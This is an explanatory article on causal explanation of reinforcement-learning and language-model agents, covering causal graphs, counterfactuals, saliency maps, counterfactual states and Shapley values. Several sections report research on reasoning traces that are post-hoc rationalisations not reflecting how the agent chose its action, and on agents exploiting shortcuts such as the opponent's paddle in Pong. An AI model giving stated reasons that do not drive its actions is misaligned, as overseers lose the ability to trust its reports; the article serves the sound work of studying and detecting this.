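# Causal Explanation of Reinforcement-Learning and Language-Model Agents

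## What makes an explanation of an agent causally correct

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. In a language agent, a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads a description of the situation, often writes out some reasoning, and issues a command that other software executes.

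People who build or supervise agents want to know why an agent did what it did, and researchers have offered many kinds of answer. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether each method explains the agent's whole policy, one stretch of interaction, or a single action. An answer may point to part of an image, an alternative that the agent passed over, or the agent's own written reasons. Each answer implies that the action or its outcome would have been different if the factor it points to had been different. This causal claim can be false even when the answer sounds sensible, and the way to test it is to change the factor and see whether the action or outcome changes.

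### The agent loop

At the start of a turn, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and adds it to the history of earlier observations and actions. Its neural network turns this history into activations, the numbers that its layers compute. A language agent may then write a reasoning trace. The agent then issues an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the next turn begins.

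The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after a given state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the policy has to use the history.

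A language agent fits this model with two additions. The first is a written reasoning step. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes an episode as a repeating series of observation, reasoning trace and action, with a single reward at the end. The reasoning step goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method that expanded the agent's set of actions to include any piece of language. A written thought does not affect the environment or produce a new observation, so it can influence events only through the agent's later choices. The second addition is the layer of activations between history and action, which *Represented but Not Used* (2026) includes as a separate variable in its model of the agent.

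A language agent's actions are also harder to identify, because they are strings whose meaning depends on the situation. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), the reply "2" means hiding from a bear in one scene of a text game and facing a lion in another.

### The loop as a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the agent loop, arrows run from the state to the observation, then to the history, the activations, the reasoning trace, and the action. Another arrow runs directly from the activations to the action, because the model still receives the whole history as input when it writes its command. The state and the action both have arrows to the next state and the reward. The policy is itself an effect of the rewards and transition probabilities in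 the process that produced it.

A researcher can intervene at several places on this graph.

| Place | Example of a change | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Paint an obstacle out of a camera image | The action |
| Features known to the agent | Withhold a car's speed but leave its position | The probabilities of the actions |
| Decision model | Lower the reward for arriving early and solve the task again | The planned action |
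| Action | Make a robot wait where it had turned | Later states and the return |
| Reasoning trace | Replace "keep lane" with "turn right" | The action |
| Activations | Copy in values from a run on another input (activation patching) | The action or the trace |

### Interventions and counterfactuals

To say exactly what such a change means, researchers turn the graph into a structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition. An SCM contains variables inside the model, background variables outside it (the noise), a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that any partially observable MDP has this form. The environment contributes equations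 such as

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ),

where S is the state, A the action and U the noise, and the policy contributes the equation that produces Aₜ from the history and some noise of its own.

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. In the simplest case the replacement is a constant, written do(X = x), but replacing one policy with another is also an intervention. Setting a variable to a value differs from observing it at that value, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In a clinic, patients' ages, rescaled, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment A to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone else. Patients recover on A if their age is below 0.4, and on B if it is below some lower threshold, say 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers and 25% of those on B do. Yet 40% of patients would recover if the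 physicians gave everyone A, and only 20% if they gave everyone B. B looks better in the records, although it is the worse treatment, because age affects both the prescription and the recovery. Logs of an agent's behaviour can mislead in the same way. If a car brakes hard only when a collision is near, hard braking and collisions will appear together in its logs.

A counterfactual goes further and asks about one case that has already happened. Suppose a delivery robot's journey time follows the equation

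T = W + L + U,

where W is the wait at a gate, L the normal driving time of the chosen route, and U an unforeseen delay that averages zero, all in minutes. (*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) works through an equation of the same shape.) Yesterday the robot waited 4 minutes, took the 10-minute route and arrived after 17. How long would the trip have taken on the 6-minute route?

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Since 17 = 4 + 10 + U, the delay was 3 minutes. Textbooks call this step abduction.
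2. Change the variable. Set L to 6 and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Recompute with the inferred noise: 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 minutes.

A forecast made without knowledge of yesterday's delay would have put the same trip at 10 minutes. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws this distinction for models that generate video of traffic. A counterfactual keeps the world that actually occurred, in which the other drivers move as they did, while direct prediction uses only the history and the new action, so the other drivers may behave differently.

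The robot's delay was easy to recover because the equation just adds it. In most agents, several values of the noise would fit the facts, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answer to a counterfactual then depends strongly on how the model describes the noise. For some counterfactuals, no amount of data can determine the answer.

### Environment, policy and internal computation

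"It moved the file because the file was unlocked" can describe any of three causal structures. The first is the environment, or what causes what in the world. The second is the policy, or how the action varies with the agent's inputs. The third is the internal computation that turned those inputs into that action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) separates the last two by building separate causal models for a planning agent. One, a model of state factors, holds the policy fixed and shows how features of the situation select an action under it. The other contains the rewards, transition probabilities and values, and shows how solving the planning problem produces the policy.

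The file example comes from an experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). The agent works in a small file system with three log files, including alpha.log, and has to archive every unlocked log without touching a locked one. The opening message says whether each file is locked. From time to time, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it flipped but not the new setting, so the agent has to work out the current setting from the history. Suppose alpha.log starts locked, the job flips its lock once, and the agent writes "alpha.log is unlocked" and moves the file.

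Each reading of the explanation has its own test. The test for the environment is to lock the file and issue the same command, in which case the move breaks the rule. The test for the policy is to give the agent a history with the opposite opening value, let it reason afresh, and see whether it still moves the file. The test for the internal computation is to keep the original history, replace the reasoning before the command, and see whether the command changes.

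These tests can disagree. Suppose an agent archives alpha.log on its third turn whether or not the file is locked. If the file happens to be unlocked, the agent's sentence about the lock is true and explains why the command succeeded, but it is false as an explanation of the policy, because the agent would have moved a locked file too. Now suppose another agent tracks the locks correctly and moves only unlocked files, but its activations determine the command before it writes anything. The lock affects the action, but the sentence about it does not, because the agent would still move the file if the sentence were changed to say "locked". Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that such a trace can agree with the observation and the action at every step and still be a post-hoc rationalisation. This consistency is necessary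 for a trace to drive the action, but not sufficient.

An explanation can also be false about the world and still correctly identify what caused the agent's action. If the agent overlooks a second flip, alpha.log is locked and the sentence is false, but the sentence may still have led to the move. Mouseli and Moayedi created this situation deliberately by building 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, then swapping the reasoning within each pair. With its own reasoning, the language model Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, close to the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked.

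When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about locks in the agent's reasoning, the move changed in just one pair. The sentence a reader would most naturally quote as the reason, "alpha.log is unlocked", therefore has little effect by itself. The command appears to follow the trace's conclusions and plan instead.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes between which such cases fall, using a premise and an intermediate step that contradict each other. The model's conclusion depends only on the intermediate step in perfect stepwise reasoning, and only on the premise in perfect skip-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B was near the stepwise extreme in the swap experiment, but the history still shifted the probability of the move, though less than the reasoning did.

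### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Many explanation methods were first developed for classifiers, which assign a label to a single input. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, can show what favoured an action at one moment but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective. A classifier can be described as an MDP agent whose episode ends after one action. The same is true of a language model trained on single replies. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this kind of training as a one-step decision problem.

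In a task with more than one step, an agent's actions change what it later observes. An agent that checks the lock of alpha.log on turn two reads a different prompt on turn three than it would have otherwise. A researcher who alters the observation on turn two can either hold the later observations as recorded or let the agent continue and include all the later effects. The two experiments can yield different estimates of the same input's importance. Altered inputs may also describe situations that could never arise. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with an older method, which counts a feature as important if changing it shifts the expected return, even where the agent could not get from its current state to the altered one.

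An agent's action can cause a failure many steps later. Buesing and colleagues ran experiments on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. A push early in a 50-step episode can make the puzzle unsolvable without reducing the reward at that moment. An explanation that considers only the final steps would then miss the cause of the failure.

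Randomness also complicates the comparison. If a researcher changes one command in the file task and reruns the rest, the background job may flip a different lock the second time, so the new command may not have caused the new outcome. Mouseli and Moayedi dealt with this by testing single decisions on saved histories, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. Over longer stretches, researchers can average many runs or hold the noise fixed, as in the robot's journey.

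An agent's return needs a separate explanation from its action. Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a counterfactual question is whether braking hard prevented an accident. A map of the pixels that triggered the braking cannot answer this, because the answer depends on the road, the other car and everything the driver did next. A similar limit applies to Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for an output among the inputs. Nashed and colleagues (2025) note that a trained policy network does not explicitly represent rewards, transition probabilities or state values, so an analysis of the network's inputs cannot assign credit to them.

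### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

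Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so raters can judge only how reasonable it looks. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

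An explanation of an agent is faithful if it reflects the agent's policy and internal computation, even if what it says about the environment is false. The agent that overlooked a flip gave a false reason, but the reason was faithful because the agent acted on it. Faithfulness is also separate from usefulness. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and stress that a trace can do so without reflecting how the policy chose its action.

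Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for agents that write out their reasoning, because an agent that chooses its command before writing and another whose choice depends on what it writes could choose the same command in every situation. Only a change to the trace or the activations would distinguish them. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures are all proxies based on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

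Jacovi and Goldberg also thought faithfulness should not be judged as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They proposed judging the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and ranges of input. Interventions suit this approach because they show how often an agent's action on a given task changes when the stated reason does.

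## Changing what the agent sees: saliency maps and counterfactual states

An agent's input is the easiest place to intervene, because a researcher can feed a trained network any image and see which action it would choose. Saliency maps and counterfactual states both rely on this. A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most change the agent's output when altered. A counterfactual state is an input close to the real one that would make the agent act differently. Most work on both uses Atari video games, where the screen is the agent's only input and researchers can redraw it.

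### Computing a saliency map

A game-playing network takes in the current frame, usually with some memory of earlier ones, and computes a number, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Many networks also output a value, which estimates the return the agent will collect from then on. A saliency map shows how much these outputs depend on each part of the frame.

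Gradient maps measure this with derivatives. The researcher runs the frame through the network, picks an output f, such as the logit of the chosen action, and works backwards through the layers to compute ∂f/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ. This derivative is the rate at which f changes as the pixel gets brighter. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, credit Wang and colleagues (2016) with extending these maps to deep reinforcement learning. The maps take little compute, since one backward pass covers the whole frame. But Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found them hard to interpret, because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce images that the game would never show.

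Greydanus and colleagues proposed blurring a small area instead and watching the output:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Pick a point on the screen and build a mask M that is highest there and fades towards zero around it.
3. Mix the two images, I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near the point and sharp elsewhere.
4. Give the network I′ in place of I, leave the earlier frames alone, and compute S = ½‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖², where ℓ is the list of logits.
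5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 points on an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarge the grid of scores to cover the screen.

Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2, 1 and 0 on the original frame, and 1, 1 and 0 after the ball is blurred. The score at the ball is then ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. Using the value estimate instead of the logits gives a second map, which shows which parts of the frame affect the agent's predicted return. Earlier methods covered part of the image with a grey square, which adds edges and a colour of its own, whereas a blur mainly gives the network less precise information about the ball's position.

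Object maps score whole objects. Iyer and colleagues (2018), whose method Atrey and colleagues also describe, find each object on the screen by matching it against a template, paint over it in the background colour, and measure the resulting change in the network's Q-values, which estimate the return from each action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five image-altering methods on four games and concluded that different situations call for different methods.

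Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents they had deliberately given a flaw. They trained networks to imitate a strong player and encoded that player's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame. Control networks received random values in the same pixels. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games. In a survey of 31 students who watched one agent of each type play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust before they saw the maps and 58.1% did afterwards. The students watched the same clips both times, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

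The planted cue was an easy case because it had its own place on the screen and the agent could use it in only one way. Most objects in a game could matter for several reasons, and a bright patch on a saliency map does not show which reason applies.

### Testing what the maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers used saliency maps. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that were based on these maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus of attention, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only 3 of the claims. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on as before. Other claims were too vague to test,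 such as one that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

A game draws its screen from a hidden state, which includes things like the positions of the objects and the score. Part of the difficulty with saliency methods is that blurring changes the screen without changing this state. It can therefore produce images that the game could never draw, and the network's behaviour on those images may be meaningless. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

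| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring the area around the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the scene left to right |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally disturbs something else that matters. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the hypothesis being tested. For example, sliding a gap in a wall sideways keeps the gap but changes its distance from the player, so it is a fair test of a claim about gaps but a fat-handed test of a claim about that distance.

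Atrey and colleagues ran such tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They also required each claim to include what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel, and many people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the bricks sideways. If the conclusion were right, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. They found instead that the tunnel's saliency depended on its position, decreasing when it moved left and increasing when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks did not preserve the pattern either, even when the researchers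 also mirrored the ball and paddle.

Atrey and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general. But they measured where the map lit up, not where the agent sent the ball, so their results support only the narrower claim that the map is poor evidence of aiming. An agent could still aim at a tunnel that its map does not highlight.

**The Amidar score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

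- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. Every change reduced the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. The saliency of the score nevertheless stayed close to its original course. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and from 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but they gave almost no indication of what would happen when the score changed.

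In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or further away. After these moves, the correlation between distance and saliency in object saliency maps was between −0.06 and 0.04 for every enemy, which is indistinguishable from zero.

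The blur maps better illustrate why intervention is necessary. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were nearer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still had a reliable correlation (−0.13). Something else that varies during play, such as the agent's location in the maze, could have produced the original pattern. As in Breakout, the experiment tested the saliency map, not the agent's skill at escaping.

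Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses that an experiment can then test.

### Why similar maps can accompany different behaviour

The way a saliency score is calculated explains some of these results. The score squares the change in the logits, so it measures the size of the change but not its direction. For example, suppose two agents each have a ghost to their left. With the ghost blurred out, both have logits of 0 for left and 0 for right. With the ghost visible, one agent has 2 for left and 0 for right, so it chases the ghost, while the other has 0 for left and 2 for right, so it flees. The score at the ghost is ½ × 2² = 2 for both agents, and their maps are identical.

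The score can also be high when the agent's behaviour does not change. Adding 1 to every logit produces a positive score but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

Another cause is that one patch of pixels can carry different information at different times. The score display in Amidar can stay bright on the saliency map whatever number it shows, even though the agent's next action depends on that number. A map of one frame also leaves out the action's later consequences, such as the early deaths in the Amidar experiment. If two regions carry the same information and the agent can rely on either, blurring them one at a time may make both look unimportant. Shapley values address this problem by altering inputs in combination.

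### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state shows how the input would have to differ for the agent to act differently, which a saliency map does not show. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that takes action a in state s, and defines the counterfactual state s′ as a minimally changed version of s in which the agent's policy chooses another action a′. In the paper's Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one alien were removed.

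Simply searching for the smallest change in the pixels does not work, because imperceptible noise can be enough to change a network's action. The altered image also has to look like the game. Olson and colleagues therefore trained networks to draw it:

1. An encoder compresses each frame to 16 numbers, and training pushes it to leave out anything that would reveal which action the agent favoured.
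2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from those 16 numbers together with the agent's action probabilities. Whatever in the picture affects the agent's choice has to come from the probabilities.
3. To explain a frame, the method takes a compressed copy of the agent's activations and adjusts it to minimise d² + log(1 − p), where d is the distance moved and p is the probability of the desired action. This makes the new action likely while staying near the starting point.
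4. The generator receives the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities, and draws the counterfactual state.

Olson and colleagues tested whether these images could help people find a defect. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and hid the player's ship from another, then matched the two so closely that neither their scores nor their play revealed the defect. Non-experts identified the flawed agent more effectively with the generated images than with real frames chosen for their similarity or with no explanation. If an object never changes in the counterfactual states, the agent probably does not use it.

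A serious weakness of this method is that the generator's training does not require the agent to choose the new action when it sees the finished image. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found that the agent chose it in only 17% to 28% of cases. The other images are false explanations, because the changes they show would not have produced that action.

Huber and colleagues treat the task as image translation, like turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. They let the agent play, sort the frames by the action it chose, and train a generator to turn frames from one group into frames from another. A second network predicts whether each result is real and which action it belongs to. The generator must also be able to turn its output back into the original frame, which discourages needless changes. This method raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%,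 depending on the agent. Part of the improvement came from preparing the training data carefully. For one Pac-Man agent, the rate fell from 59% to 45% when the researchers skipped steps such as removing duplicate frames and balancing the actions.

A researcher can catch the remaining failures by showing each picture to the agent and discarding those that do not change its action. This check is imperfect for agents that detect motion by taking in four successive frames. The generator draws only one frame, so Huber and colleagues repeated it four times, which means the agent was responding to a scene in which nothing moved.

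Huber and colleagues tested whether these pictures help people understand an agent. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had most to gain from eating ghosts that had turned blue, another earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third earned it for every step it survived. Participants saw five situations for each agent and could score up to three points for naming the objects that mattered most to its strategy.

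| Explanation | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.001) and than the older method (p = 0.038). These results call for some caution because the groups may have differed in diligence. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded those who never looked at the counterfactuals, answered nonsensically or rushed, which removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations.

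The gain from counterfactuals also did not make participants better at choosing which agent should play for them, whether the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. People often assume that a cautious Pac-Man player will score more, but an aggressive one can earn many points by eating blue ghosts.

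### States the agent could reach

Two screens can look almost the same and be many moves apart, or impossible to get between. A picture of a maze with one wall missing is a small change to the image, but it is no use as advice if the player cannot remove walls. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted how few methods existed for reinforcement learning at all, and those available judged closeness by the features of the image. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, instead look for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would make the desired choice. They score each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low:

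- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity** is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions. If it would take each of two actions with probability 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
- **Stochastic certainty** is 1 minus the probability that the agent, having followed the sequence, makes the desired choice. It matters where chance can change the situation on the way.

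Fidelity here means how typical the route is, and is separate from the faithfulness of an explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the need for it with an agent that can open a door with either a red or a blue key. If the agent's policy prefers the blue key, saying that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red one gives a misleading picture of how it behaves, even if the statement is true.

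The method searches a tree of possible futures. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and the search mostly explores promising branches but still tries neglected ones. It estimates certainty by running a sequence of actions several times in a simulator. Finally, it keeps only the states in which the agent chooses the desired action and returns the one with the lowest combined score.

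Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on a 5 by 5 grid where the agent tries to shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its line of fire. All of RACCER's counterfactuals obeyed the rules of the game and produced the desired action. Of GANterfactual-RL's, 76% obeyed the rules and 58% produced the desired action. But RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases, while GANterfactual-RL always produced one. Most of RACCER's failures concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take. The comparison somewhat favours RACCER, because it was designed to optimise several of the measures and GANterfactual-RL was designed for images.

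In a user study, 63 people saw RACCER's explanations and 58 saw those of GANterfactual-RL. They then predicted what each of two agents would do in 10 new situations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one prediction in 20. When asked which agent would suit a given goal, the RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it how much either method helped.

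A counterfactual state should be reachable if the user wants to know how to get a different decision, but a user asking what the agent responds to may learn more from an impossible state, such as the same maze without its ghost. RACCER searches forward in time, so several things may change before the agent reaches the counterfactual state. The result shows when the agent would act differently, but it may not isolate the feature that caused the present action.

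The newest comparison, from August 2026, tests these methods outside simple games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages. The agent observes 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station and the weather. The researchers picked 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a great deal and used each method to look for a similar situation where the agent would act differently. Besides the original RACCER, they tested two variants that replace its tree search with an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance is based on future actions, and RACCER-Rewind is based on what the agent could have done differently in the past.

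| Method | Time per explanation | Realistic states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER (tree search) | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

All four methods produced an explanation in 99% of cases. GANterfactual-RL was almost instant once trained, but training took more than half a day. It also generated states that broke basic constraints, such as a station holding more bikes than its capacity. The RACCER methods avoid this because every state they return comes from the simulator, so they cannot run without one. An explanation that changes 69% of the features, or even 31% of 38, gives the reader a lot to sort through. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people found any of the explanations useful.

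### The Pong agents that watched the wrong object

Pong, a simple Atari game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, shows what a successful diagnosis requires. Greydanus and colleagues applied their method to a strong Pong agent. As the ball approached, the saliency map showed that the agent depended heavily on its own paddle and little on anything else, "not even the ball". They suggested that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had adapted too closely to one opponent. They did not test this explanation with an experiment, and it is one of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey.

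*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found a more specific problem. Its saliency maps for differently trained Pong agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, which is what a sensible player would look at. The problem became apparent through another type of agent, designed to be readable. This agent extracts the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

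An agent can find the ball by looking at the opponent's paddle, because the computer opponent moves it up when the ball is higher and down when the ball is lower. In a sample of recorded play, the heights of the paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

The decision tree showed this only for the readable agent. To test whether ordinary networks had learned the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. An agent that followed the ball would still have had all the information it needed. In normal play, the networks had won by an average of 16.4 points, while random play lost by an average of 20.7. With the opponent hidden, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play.

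This alone does not show that the agents used the opponent's paddle as a shortcut, because the networks had never seen a screen with only one paddle and might have failed on any unfamiliar image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second intervention that addresses this objection. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is heading for the agent. Everything remains visible and the ball moves as usual, but the opponent's height no longer reveals the ball's. For a claim about the ball, this intervention is semantics-preserving. The agents' performance dropped here too, as expected if they relied on the shortcut.

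Delfosse and colleagues then retrained their readable agent without the opponent in its inputs. The retrained agent won the normal game by an average of 17.5 points and could also play with the opponent hidden. Good play therefore never required the opponent's position, and the agents had relied on it only because it was available.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position, although Delfosse and colleagues later called the problem previously unknown. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in a network that received the positions as numbers instead of an image, so flickering images cannot fully explain it.

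Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to other games, choosing changes that should make play easier or leave its difficulty about the same. One change stops the cars on a road the player has to cross. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, although they always played it last, after more practice. The best of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Such a drop shows that an agent depends on something the change disturbed. To identify what that is, researchers need a more selective change, such as holding the Pong paddle still, which breaks one relationship and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

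## Dividing credit among state features with Shapley values

Shapley values measure what each feature adds to every combination of the other features. They can therefore credit two features that carry the same information, while blurring one feature at a time may miss both. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. They are easiest to interpret when the agent observes a list of named features, such as a car's speed and position.

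### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's setting is a game with a set F of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives the value that each subset of players, or coalition, can achieve. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which v changes when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average receipt over all orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

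where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and the other has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can win it but none can win alone. Whichever party joins second therefore turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

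Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between having all the players and having none.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in those games.
- **Symmetry:** two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal credit.
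- **Nullity:** a player that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

The axioms settle how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but they leave the choice of v open.

### What the agent would do with less information

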